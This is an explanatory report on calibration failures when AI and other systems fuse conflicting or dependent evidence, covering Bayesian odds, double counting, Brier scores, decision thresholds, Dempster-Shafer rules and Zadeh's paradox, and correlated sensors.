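# Calibration Failures When AI Systems Combine Conflicting Evidence for High-Stakes Judgments

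## What does it mean to combine evidence and be well calibrated?

Evidence fusion means combining several reports or measurements into one judgment or estimate. People do it because sources fail in different ways. A car's radar typically measures distance well and sideways position less well, while a camera does the opposite. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses this example to show how a combined estimate can be more accurate than one from either sensor alone. One of the first formal definitions came from the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence research body, whose lexicon described fusion as a process of associating, correlating and combining data from one or more sources (Beddar-Wiesing and Bieshaar, *Multi-Sensor Data and Knowledge Fusion*, 2020).

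AI systems now combine sensor readings, database entries, documents, human testimony and the output of other models. Some are decision-support systems, which gather information, rank options or make recommendations while a person makes the formal decision. Armed forces use some of these to help choose targets. The output often includes a probability, and people act on it. A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often the judgments it makes at that confidence are right. It is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than that rate, and underconfident if it is lower. Combining evidence tends to produce overconfidence, because each additional report that agrees raises the probability, even if it adds no new information.

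The example throughout is a building that may be a military site. Half of all buildings like it are military sites, so the probability is 0.5 before any reports arrive. A source observes or originates information, a report is one message carrying that information, and one source can produce many reports. Each report is right 80% of the time, meaning that a military site produces a report of "military" in 80% of cases and an ordinary building does so in 20%. Three reports arrive, and all of them are "military". How confident should anyone be that the building is a military site?

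### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule answers this most simply in terms of odds, the ratio of the probability for a claim to the probability against it:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of receiving a report if the claim is true, divided by the chance of receiving it if the claim is false. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, by the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, gives the rule as R = PL, where R is the revised odds, P is the prior odds and L is the likelihood ratio. In his example, foreign troops deploy to a border. If an analyst thinks the deployment is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2, and the odds of war double.

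Evidence that is about as likely whether a hypothesis is true or false hardly changes the odds. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes CIA work from the 1970s that included identifying military units and installations in photographs, a task similar to the building problem. A group of ten tanks might have a 90% chance of appearing if the unit is a motorised rifle battalion and a 10% chance if it is infantry, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. By contrast, an analyst might rate a gloomy remark by Israel's finance minister 99% likely if Israel was planning an attack and 80% likely if it was not. That remark would raise a 10% probability of attack to only 12%.

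The likelihood ratio of one report about the building is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Even odds become 4 to 1 after the first report, which is a probability of 0.8. The second report makes it 16 to 1, or 0.941, and the third 64 to 1, or 0.985. Counting cases gives the same answer. If 1,000 buildings each have three such reports, all three agree for about 520 buildings and are right for 512 of those.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On the log-odds scale, each report for the claim adds 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) and each report against it subtracts 1.39. Robots build maps this way. The software divides the floor into cells and keeps a running log-odds that each cell is occupied. According to *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026), each update takes one addition, plus one operation that keeps the total from becoming extreme.

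One of the two assumptions in this arithmetic is that each report is right 80% of the time. If the reports are right only 70% of the time, three that agree justify a confidence of only 0.927, and a system that assumes 80% is overconfident even when the sources are independent. In the robot maps, this kind of error mattered more than the choice of combination rule.

The other requirement is conditional independence: once the true answer is fixed, knowing one report doesn't help you predict the next. Good reports about the same building tend to agree because they describe the same building, and this doesn't violate the requirement. Zlotnick stated the requirement in terms of likelihoods, which may depend on the hypothesis but not on the earlier pattern of evidence. Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if this requirement is met.

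### Copies and contradictions

Suppose one informant told three offices the same thing, and each office filed a report. If the informant was wrong, all three reports are wrong. Once the first report is known, the second and third would be the same whether or not the building was a military site, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and they add no evidence. Together, the three reports justify a probability of 80% that the building is a military site. A system that misses the copying states 98.5% but is right 80% of the time. Over 100 such buildings, it makes about twenty mistakes instead of the one or two expected at 98.5%.

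This is double counting, or treating reports that share an origin as if each were independent evidence. Such reports are dependent, meaning that when one is wrong, the other is more likely to be wrong too. To prevent double counting, Schweitzer's team required an analyst who saw two items as overlapping to rate only one of them.

Dependence comes in degrees, and the house rule fits only the extreme case. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measures dependence as the correlation between the correctness of two reports from one source. When each report is right 65% of the time, three agreeing reports are worth three independent reports at zero correlation, 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, about 1.3 at 0.6, and one at full correlation. With the building's 80% reports, the same model gives a probability of 0.90 at a correlation of 0.3 and 0.85 at 0.6. Even a modest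 correlation therefore removes most of the gain from the extra reports. These calculations require the correlation, which is often unknown in practice.

Conflict is a different matter. It means that reports support incompatible answers to the same question, and there is nothing pathological about it. Independent reports of the quality assumed here contradict each other on 48% of buildings. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* likewise lists correlated data streams and contradictory readings as separate defects, and a set of reports can have either, both or neither:

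| The three reports | Probability if treated as independent | Probability warranted |
|---|---|---|
| All for, independent | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| All for, copies of one report | 98.5% | 80% |
| Two for, one against, independent | 80% | 80% |
| Two for (one a copy of the other), one against | 80% | 50% |

In the last row, conflict and dependence occur together. The evidence is tied at one report against one, but the naive sum turns it into a four-to-one majority. The second row is arguably more dangerous, because copies never contradict each other and the reader of the file sees only agreement.

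The third row is correct if the sources are 80% reliable, but it treats the dissenting report as a chance error. A contradiction can also be a reason to doubt that the sources are that reliable.

### What calibration measures

A single building cannot show that 98.5% was the wrong number, because even if it turns out to be a school, events with a probability of 1.5% sometimes happen. Brom and Weigang (2026) stress in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an audit of AI decision models, that calibration is a property of groups of predictions. Among all the answers given with confidence c, a share c should be right.

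A reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. It plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of cases in which the claim turned out true on the vertical axis. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. The system that misses the copying has a point well below it, because its claims are true only 80% of the time when it states a probability of 98.5%. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) explains that parts of the curve away from the diagonal show miscalibration, and that long flat stretches show that the system has trouble telling cases apart.

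People can also be underconfident when they combine evidence. The CIA's *Theorem for Prediction* recounts a test in which people judged, item by item, how strongly a series of events pointed to war. Their likelihood ratios implied odds of 19 to 1, or 95%, but when asked for an overall view, they typically gave 2 to 1, or 67%. If the item-by-item ratings were sound, these people were badly underconfident, and a machine that multiplied the ratios would have helped them. However, if the items are copies of one another, multiplying their ratios counts the same evidence more than once.

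When the judgment is a quantity rather than a yes or no, the counterpart of calibration is interval coverage, the share of a system's "95%" intervals that contain the true value. Suppose two readings of the building's position along a street each have a standard error of 10 metres. One reading alone gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 19.6 metres. Averaging two independent readings halves the variance and shrinks the interval to plus or minus 13.9 metres. If the second reading is a copy of the first, averaging does not reduce the error, so the narrower interval contains the true position only 83% of the time. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses the same case, with variances of 1 that fall to 0.5 if the estimates are independent and should stay at 1 if they are copies.

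There is little public information on all this for language models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included calibration curves. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that no major model release since then has explicitly evaluated calibration.

### Ranking well with the wrong numbers

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the claim is true than to cases where it is false. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, stretching every probability towards 0 or 1 without changing the order leaves it the same.

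Medicine has the clearest example. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) use a validation study of two million British patients to compare two models that predict ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. If treatment starts at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011 selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and NICE Framingham selects 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUC would therefore nearly double the number of men treated.

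Other models show the same pattern. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared five models for deep vein thrombosis with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84. In parts of the risk range, one overestimated risk and another underestimated it.

The Brier score covers both qualities at once. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the building is a military site and 0 if it is not, so lower is better. It is also what statisticians call strictly proper: a forecaster who states anything other than their real belief worsens their own expected score. For a group of cases with stated probability p, in which a share q turns out true, the average squared error is

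(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The left-hand term is the penalty for a wrong number, and it vanishes when p equals q. Averaging over all groups and rearranging, a derivation that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out in a few lines, gives the three-part split that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate. Resolution, the discrimination term, measures how much the true frequencies in the different groups vary around that base rate.

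In the building example, half of all buildings are military, so uncertainty is 0.25. Three copies of one report sort the buildings into a group that is 80% military and a group that is 20% military, so resolution is 0.3², or 0.09. A system that recognises the copies states 80% and 20%, has no calibration error, and scores 0.16. A system that misses them states 98.5% and 1.5%. It sorts the buildings the same way, so its resolution is the same, but its calibration error is 0.034 and it scores 0.194. That is still better than the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time, so a respectable overall score can hide serious overconfidence.

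Two cases show why the parts need to be read together. The person who always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated but useless. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) points out that the base-rate forecast is the only forecast that is reliable but has no discrimination. Resolution also ignores direction, so in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) a classifier that always outputs the exact opposite of the truth earns the maximum resolution. The failure shows up in its calibration error, which is also at the maximum.

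### Acting at a threshold

Wrong probabilities do harm mainly when the number itself triggers an action. If people only need a ranked list, such as which buildings to examine first, the probabilities can be wrong without doing much harm, as long as the order is right.

The threshold for acting should depend on how bad each of the two possible errors is. If acting against an ordinary building is 19 times as bad as leaving a military site alone, acting is the better choice only when the probability that the building is a military site exceeds 19/20, or 95%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that calibrated probabilities are convenient because users can adjust the threshold when the relative harm of the errors changes, without changing the system.

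When the three copied reports arrive, the system outputs 98.5%, which clears the threshold, while the warranted 80% falls well short. Suppose wrongly leaving a building alone means a loss of 1 unit and wrongly acting means a loss of 19. At a true probability of 0.8, acting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 and leaving the building alone has an expected loss of 0.8, so the overconfidence adds 3 units of expected loss per building. Jakaite and Schetinin (2026), in *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees*, prove that this extra loss is at most the sum of the two error losses times the gap between the stated and true probabilities. They also show that it arises when the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold. With a threshold of 70%, the same error would not have changed the decision. High-stakes decisions set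 high thresholds, and double counting can push a middling probability above them.

Brom and Weigang tested such gates on AI decision models, some with open weights and one, Jev, available only through its vendor. A gate lets the model decide alone whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold, which is set to achieve a target accuracy among those decisions. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.96. Yet when the researchers set the threshold where accuracy in a sample looked sufficient, the gate missed its target in 147 of 190 evaluations. A stricter procedure, which adds a statistical margin of safety, met the target in all 190 evaluations, but the test data there resembled the sample. On different data, the results were worse. A gate for Jev with a threshold set on English text met a 95% accuracy target in only 8 of 51 other language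 settings.

If past cases show that a stated "98.5%" means 80%, the obvious fix is to relabel the output or raise the decision threshold to match. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that relabeling removes the loss due to miscalibration, and that raising the threshold does too, provided the true frequency rises with the stated one. It also notes that a number can be right on average and still be wrong for some groups.

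Fusion readily produces such groups. For example, a system might assess 1,000 buildings with three independent reports each and another 1,000 with three copies of a single report each, where every report has an 80% chance of being right. All three reports agree on 520 buildings in the independent set and on every building in the copied set. The system outputs the same confidence for all 1,520 and is right on 1,312 of them, or 86%. Relabeling the output as 86% makes the reliability diagram look perfect, but that number is too low for the independent reports, which are right 98.5% of the time when they agree, and too high for the copies, which are right 80% of the time. Because both kinds of building have the same score, no threshold can separate them without information about where the reports came from.

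## What goes wrong when trusted sources contradict each other?

The calculation for the building with one dissenting report took the sources' reliability for granted. That is harder to do when two sources contradict each other and both are almost certain. Engineers and statisticians have argued about this case for more than forty years, mostly in connection with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. The statistician Arthur Dempster laid its foundations in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book. *Make evidence theory probabilistic again* (Xu, Yang and Wang, 2025) lists sensor fusion, fault detection and medical diagnosis among its uses. Some neural networks also use it to combine their inputs.

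### Mass, belief and plausibility

In ordinary probability, a source must divide all its confidence among the individual answers. A source that knows nothing about the building would typically enter 50% for "military" and 50% for "ordinary", the same numbers as a source with good evidence that the chances are even.

Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these two situations because it lets a source assign confidence to a set of answers without dividing it among them. The amount assigned to a set is its mass, and the masses add up to 1. An analyst might assign 0.6 to "military" and 0.1 to "ordinary", and leave the remaining 0.3 uncommitted by assigning it to "military or ordinary". An analyst who knows nothing would leave the full mass of 1 uncommitted.

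The belief in an answer is the total mass on sets that lie entirely within it, and its plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap it. Here "military" has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. People usually read these as lower and upper bounds on an unknown probability, as Tchamova and Dezert explain in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*.

Dempster's rule combines two sources that are independent and reliable. It multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other and assigns each product to whatever the two sets have in common. Some pairs have nothing in common, and the sum of their products is the conflict, K. The rule drops those products and divides the rest by 1 − K, so that the masses add up to 1 again. This last step is normalisation:

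m(A) = (sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs whose overlap is A) / (1 − K)

Suppose a camera analyst assigns 0.6 to "military" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted, while an informant assigns 0.5 to "ordinary" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. "Military" and "ordinary" exclude each other, so K = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The other products are 0.3 for "military", 0.2 for "ordinary" and 0.2 uncommitted. Dividing each by 1 − K = 0.7 gives 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29, which seems a sensible summary of a mild disagreement.

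The rule is also associative, meaning that the grouping of the reports doesn't affect the result. A system can therefore add reports one at a time as they arrive and keep only the running total.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, best known for fuzzy logic, published the standard objection in 1979. Two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first gives meningitis 0.99 and tumour 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and tumour 0.01. There are only four products:

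| | Second doctor: concussion (0.99) | Second doctor: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **First doctor: meningitis (0.99)** | 0.9801, no overlap | 0.0099, no overlap |
| **First doctor: tumour (0.01)** | 0.0099, no overlap | 0.0001, tumour |

The conflict is 0.9801 + 0.0099 + 0.0099 = 0.9999. Normalisation divides the one surviving product, 0.0001, by 1 − 0.9999, which is also 0.0001. The result is certainty that the patient has a tumour, although both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

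The size of the shared mass makes no difference, so the answer would still be 1 even if both doctors had given the tumour one chance in a billion. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes a wider family of examples in which the output doesn't depend on the input numbers, and calls this hard to accept in practical fusion.

Ordinary probability has the same problem. If we treat the doctors' numbers as independent evidence and start with the three diseases equally likely, we multiply the two numbers for each disease. Meningitis gets 0.99 × 0 = 0, concussion gets 0 × 0.99 = 0 and tumour gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. After rescaling, the tumour again has a probability of 1. Adding log-odds performs the same multiplication.

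The zeros cause this, because no amount of evidence from one doctor can outweigh a zero from the other. Suppose each doctor moves 0.001 from the tumour to the other doctor's diagnosis, a change neither would notice when filling in a form. The first doctor now gives 0.99 to meningitis, 0.001 to concussion and 0.009 to the tumour. The same multiplication then gives 0.48 each to meningitis and concussion, and the tumour falls from 1 to 0.04.

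### What else can be done with the conflict?

One remedy, discounting, adjusts each source's report before the reports are combined. It multiplies each mass by the source's reliability and leaves the remainder uncommitted. At 90% reliability, the first doctor's report becomes 0.891 for meningitis, 0.009 for tumour and 0.1 uncommitted. Uncommitted mass is compatible with every diagnosis, so when the second doctor's report is discounted too, its zero for meningitis no longer rules meningitis out.

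Other remedies change the rule. Ronald Yager's rule moves the conflict to the uncommitted mass. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule assigns each conflicting product to the union of the two answers, so the conflict between meningitis and concussion becomes mass on "meningitis or concussion". Philippe Smets's rule skips normalisation and keeps the conflict on the empty set, which represents no answer.

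PCR5, short for proportional conflict redistribution rule no. 5, divides each conflicting product between the two answers that produced it, in proportion to their masses. The 0.9801 is split evenly, and each 0.0099 is split 99 to 1 against the tumour. Applied to Zadeh's numbers, the methods give:

| Method | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
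| Discounting to 90%, then Dempster's rule | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 uncommitted |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 uncommitted |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.0099 on each of the other two pairs |
| PCR5 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | none |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the empty set |

Yager's rule is safe here but nearly useless. It gives a tumour a plausibility of 1, which loses even the one point on which the doctors agreed, that a tumour is unlikely. Dubois and Prade's rule keeps that point, with a plausibility of 0.02 for the tumour, but it doesn't favour either of the two main diagnoses. Its result might help a physician choose the next test, but not a treatment.

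Both rules also give up associativity, so their results can depend on the order in which reports are combined. Suppose a third doctor gives the same opinion as the first. If a system using Yager's rule adds this report last, meningitis gets 0.99. If it combines the two matching opinions first and then adds the dissenting one, meningitis gets 0, and 0.98 is left uncommitted. Dubois and Prade's rule behaves in much the same way. With PCR5, the two orders give meningitis 0.83 and 0.51. A system can avoid this by storing every report and combining them all at once, but that is demanding for a sensor system that updates many times a second.

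Another drawback of PCR5 is that its three output numbers look like a confident finding of even chances and don't show that the doctors disagreed. PCR5 also lowers the figure for a tumour, the doctors' only point of agreement, to 0.0003, far below the 0.01 that both gave it. In *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, Daniel calls this kind of drop non-intuitive when discussing a different rule that produces the same figures.

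Discounting keeps associativity and gives a reasonable answer, but somebody has to supply the reliability figure. In this example, the figure doesn't have to be accurate. At 99% reliability, the tumour gets 0.015, and it becomes the leading answer only when each doctor's reliability exceeds about 99.99%, which hardly any human source or sensor could reach. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* says that discounting can help but does not cure the rule, because the conflict may remain high afterwards; in this example, K is still 0.81 at 90% reliability.

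### Is the rule wrong, or the description of the sources?

The computer scientist Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that Zadeh's result comes from a poor model of the doctors, and Daniel makes the same case in more detail. If both doctors are fully reliable, the first has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out meningitis, so a tumour is the only diagnosis left. Certainty is then correct, even if a tumour seemed unlikely at first.

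Daniel explains the apparent paradox by arguing that real doctors don't mean their zeros literally. He rewrites the reports so that one doctor gives concussion 0.89 and leaves 0.10 uncommitted, while the other gives meningitis 0.80 and leaves 0.14 uncommitted, with small masses elsewhere. Dempster's rule then gives concussion 0.55, meningitis 0.35 and tumour 0.01, which is not an odd result, even though the conflict is still high.

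*DSmT*, a presentation of the theory behind PCR5, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* adds that, in practice, users have no theory for judging beforehand whether to trust the rule's output. This complaint seems fair, because when a fusion system receives a zero, the data field doesn't show whether the source meant "impossible" or "I didn't consider it".

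Tchamova and Dezert argue that Dempster's rule gives bad results even when there is little conflict. Their counterexample is a formula, and the following numbers fit it. The first doctor gives 0.6 to meningitis and 0.4 to "meningitis or concussion". The second gives 0.6 to "meningitis or concussion" and 0.1 to tumour, and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. The conflict is only 0.1, and the rule returns 0.6 for meningitis and 0.4 for "meningitis or concussion", the same as the first doctor's opinion. If the second doctor instead gives 0.9 to tumour and 0.06 to "meningitis or concussion", and leaves 0.04 uncommitted, the conflict rises to 0.9 but the result doesn't change.

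Tchamova and Dezert call this the "dictatorial power" of one source. PCR5 does respond to the change, raising the belief assigned to a tumour from 0.02 to 0.57.

Tchamova and Dezert also consider and reject the obvious defence. It holds that the first doctor gave the tumour a plausibility of zero, so anyone who trusts that doctor must remove it from the list. The rest of the second doctor's report then adds nothing, because it doesn't distinguish meningitis from concussion. They object that this reasoning treats one doctor's partial knowledge as absolute truth and adjusts only the other doctor's report. They say that two equally reliable sources should count equally.

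The defence identifies the cause correctly, though. If the first doctor's report is discounted by 5%, Dempster's rule gives the tumour 0.006 in the low-conflict case and 0.31 in the high-conflict case, so the second doctor's opinion now counts. The counterexample shows that the rule can fail without a high K, so checking K alone won't catch every failure. But like Zadeh's example, it depends on a zero that no other evidence can revise. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* (Aragão and Alcântara, 2024) proposes a new rule to solve it, but that rule still gives the tumour zero.

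Smets's version skips normalisation. The low-conflict case then leaves 0.1 on the empty set and the high-conflict case leaves 0.9, so the two outputs no longer look alike. In *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, Pichon and Denœux (2010) defend this rule by proving that, within a certain family of rules, it commits to the least that the evidence allows. They note that it assumes every source is reliable and independent. If only one of the two sources is known to be reliable, and nobody knows which, they recommend a disjunctive rule that takes unions instead of intersections. On Zadeh's numbers, this disjunctive rule gives the same result as Dubois and Prade's rule. A separate "cautious" rule covers evidence that overlaps.

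#### Does the rule agree with Bayes?

Researchers also disagree about whether Dempster's rule generalises Bayes' rule. Brodzik and Enders (2011), in *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory*, present a case with some conflict where the rule's masses differ from the probabilities given by the law of total probability. Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, say that the two rules give different results whenever the prior probabilities are informative. Xu and colleagues argue that the rules are equivalent when each mass is on a single answer, provided that the prior is used only once, as the first piece of evidence, and each later report is entered as a rescaled likelihood.

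The building example shows how both can be right. Suppose only 10% of buildings are military sites, and two independent reports of "military" each have a likelihood ratio of 4. If the prior and the two likelihoods enter separately, as Xu and colleagues require, the odds are 1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9, or 64%, which is what Bayes' rule gives. But suppose each source starts from the same 10% and reports its own probability of 31%. Dempster's rule multiplies those odds and returns 16%, which is lower than either report alone, because it counts the low base rate twice. Designers therefore need to know whether a source's number already includes a prior, and an AI model's confidence score doesn't come with that information.

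#### Two tests that settle less than they seem to

In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, which dates from the 1980s, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) propose a way to tell in advance whether evidence can be combined. They picture a table with one row per individual and one column per source. Two sources can be combined only if some table exists in which the two entries in every row overlap. The doctors fail this test because any table with "meningitis" in 99% of one column and "concussion" in 99% of the other must contain rows whose entries do not overlap.

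However, the test excludes far too much. If every entry is a single answer, the two columns have to match in every row, so the test rules out combining any two probability distributions that are not identical. It would also exclude almost all ordinary Bayesian updating. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replies with a model that uses conditional masses and argues that Zadeh's restriction doesn't affect the use of Dempster's rule in that model.

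Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the matter with an electrical circuit. It had three lamps and two branches, and the currents in each branch were set to match one doctor's opinion, using 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.99 and 0.01. With both branches switched on, the lamps for the two main diagnoses each drew about 45% of the current and the tumour lamp drew 10%. They conclude that nature doesn't follow Dempster's rule. But currents that meet at a lamp add up, so the circuit computes an average whatever the numbers stand for. It has no true diagnosis to check a rule against, so the experiment gives little evidence about which rule a hospital should use.

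The two sides of this heated dispute give similar practical advice. Daniel advises against Dempster's rule when the sources are only partly reliable and their reports conflict strongly, which he says is common in real applications. *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a critics' paper, says the rule suits certain situations but that nobody has clearly identified them.

### Conflict as evidence about the sources

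A conflict of 0.9999 would be very strange if both doctors were reliable, so it is strong evidence that at least one of them isn't. The discounted calculation shows how strong. Treat each doctor's 90% as the chance that the report carries any information at all. Before anyone reads the reports, the chance that both are informative is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If both are informative, only 0.0001 of the mass avoids a contradiction. If at least one is uninformative, which has a chance of 0.19, no contradiction arises. By Bayes' rule, the chance that both doctors are reliable is now

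0.81 × 0.0001 / (0.81 × 0.0001 + 0.19) ≈ 0.0004

The contradiction cut it from 81% to 0.04%. If both doctors had given meningitis 0.99 and tumour 0.01, it would have stayed at about 81%.

Dempster's rule without discounting can't account for this, because it assumes both sources are completely reliable. Normalisation removes the conflict from the result, so the user sees only "tumour, 1". If each doctor's report is informative 99% of the time, the tumour is the right diagnosis in fewer than 2% of cases with these two reports, but the undiscounted rule gives it a probability of 100% in all of them.

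Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk (2025), in *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox*, recommend that AI systems report K to the user as a warning of corrupted data, expert disagreement or an error in the model. This advice is sound even though their replacement for the rule doesn't work as described. They take the smaller of the two doctors' values for each diagnosis and report that meningitis and concussion both remain fully possible. But each doctor considers the other's diagnosis impossible, so the smaller value is zero for both diagnoses.

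Smets intended the mass on the empty set to serve as such an alarm. The first of its two weaknesses appears when someone needs a probability to act on. Smets's method for producing one divides by 1 − K, so *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* objects that he has only postponed normalisation. In Zadeh's example, this division returns the probability of a tumour to 100%, so the alarm helps only if someone checks it before asking for the final number.

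The conflict alarm also goes off too easily. Lefèvre and Elouedi (2013), in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm*, point out that the mass on the empty set tends towards 1 as the number of sources grows, even if nothing is wrong. Ten sources that all give "military" 0.8 and "ordinary" 0.2 agree perfectly, yet the conflict is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 0.2¹⁰, or 0.89. Martin, in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, therefore says that this quantity isn't really conflict. Lefèvre and Elouedi's solution is to measure the distance between the reports and keep the conflict only to that extent. The ten matching reports have a distance of 0 and raise no alarm, while the two doctors' reports have a distance of 0.99, so nearly all their conflict remains.

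Even a good conflict alarm can't identify the source at fault. Lefèvre and Elouedi explain that one sensor might disagree with the rest because it is broken, or because an obstacle hides the target from all the others. Discounting that sensor helps if it is broken but throws away the best evidence if it has the only clear view. The belief masses can be identical in both cases, so telling them apart takes information from outside the fusion rule, such as a maintenance record, the sensor's position or a new observation.

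## What goes wrong when sources share an origin?

Unlike a contradiction, dependence between sources usually isn't visible in the reports. When the three reports about the building were copies, two of them added no evidence. More often, each source adds some evidence of its own, and it is hard to work out how much they provide together.

### The effective number of sources

Suppose n instruments measure the building's position along its street. Each has an error variance of σ², and any two of their errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the average adds up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², then divides by n²:

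variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of k independent readings would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981), Robert Winkler modelled dependent sources and found that the combined result is quite sensitive to how dependent they are. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Clemen and Winkler calculated how many independent sources a dependent set is equivalent to, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

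The table shows what happens at r = 0.25 if each reading has a standard error of 10 metres. The last column is the share of cases in which the interval that assumes independence contains the true position.

| Readings | Effective number | 95% interval assuming independence | 95% interval warranted | Actual coverage of the first interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ±19.6 m | ±19.6 m | 95% |
| 2 | 1.6 | ±13.9 m | ±15.5 m | 92% |
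| 10 | 3.1 | ±6.2 m | ±11.2 m | 72% |
| 100 | 3.9 | ±2.0 m | ±9.9 m | 30% |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | ±0.6 m | ±9.8 m | 10% |

Ten sources provide about as much information as three independent ones, and no number of them can provide more than 1/r, which is four. This is because each error combines a part common to all the instruments, with a standard error of 5 metres here, and a part specific to one instrument. Averaging shrinks only the second part. Collecting more data therefore makes the overconfidence worse, because the stated error keeps falling towards zero while the real error levels off at 5 metres.

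*Why Are Experts Correlated?* applies the same result to human judges and concludes that consulting many of them often isn't worthwhile, although experts agree much more in some fields than in others.

The formula applies to estimates of a quantity when the estimates have equal variances and are equally correlated. The results are slightly different for yes-or-no reports. Three reports with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 1.9 independent reports by this formula and 1.7 in the model that Shao and colleagues used.

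The same problem arose early in machine learning with the naive Bayes classifier, a common basis for spam filters. It multiplies one likelihood ratio per word, as if words occurred independently within spam and within ordinary mail. Suppose ten words always appear together because they come from one stock sentence, and each doubles the odds of spam. The classifier multiplies the odds by 1,024, when the sentence justifies a factor of 2. It may still sort the mail well, since the odds often favour the correct class, but its probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, showed that m dependent experts are worth k independent ones, where k is at most m. He suggested either training the experts so that their opinions are relatively independent or modelling the dependence when combining them.

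### How networks create dependence

Sources can become dependent without any copying. Suppose two trackers follow the same vehicle with separate sensors and never exchange data. Each runs a Kalman filter, which predicts the vehicle's next position from a model of its motion and then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. If the vehicle brakes unexpectedly, both predictions are too far ahead by the same amount.

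Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Leon Campo analysed this effect in 1986. Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck (2021), in *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions*, write it as two updates to the covariance of the trackers' errors. For a position along a line, they reduce to:

after prediction: covariance + Q

after measurement: covariance × (1 − K₁)(1 − K₂)

Q is the variance of the motion that the model doesn't capture, and K₁ and K₂ are the fractions by which each tracker moves its prediction towards the measurement. Suppose each tracker starts with an error variance of 1, Q is 1, and each sensor's measurements have a variance of 2. Prediction raises each tracker's variance to 2. Each tracker then moves its prediction halfway towards its measurement, which brings the variance back to 1. The covariance between the trackers' errors starts at 0, rises to 1 after the prediction and falls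 to 0.25 after the measurement. It is 0.31 after the next round and eventually settles at 0.33. Although the trackers use independent instruments and have no contact with each other, together they provide only as much information as 1.5 independent sources. Software that fuses them as independent calculates a variance of 0.5, but the real variance is 0.67.

Dependence does little harm if its size is known, because Bar-Shalom and Campo's formulas give the best weights for any known correlation. For example, if one reading has a variance of 1 and another has a variance of 4, the best combination has a variance of 0.8 when they are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the poorer reading is zero, and the variance stays at 1. At a correlation of 0.8, its best weight is −1/3. The poorer reading then consists largely of the shared error, so subtracting some of it helps, and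 the variance falls back to 0.8.

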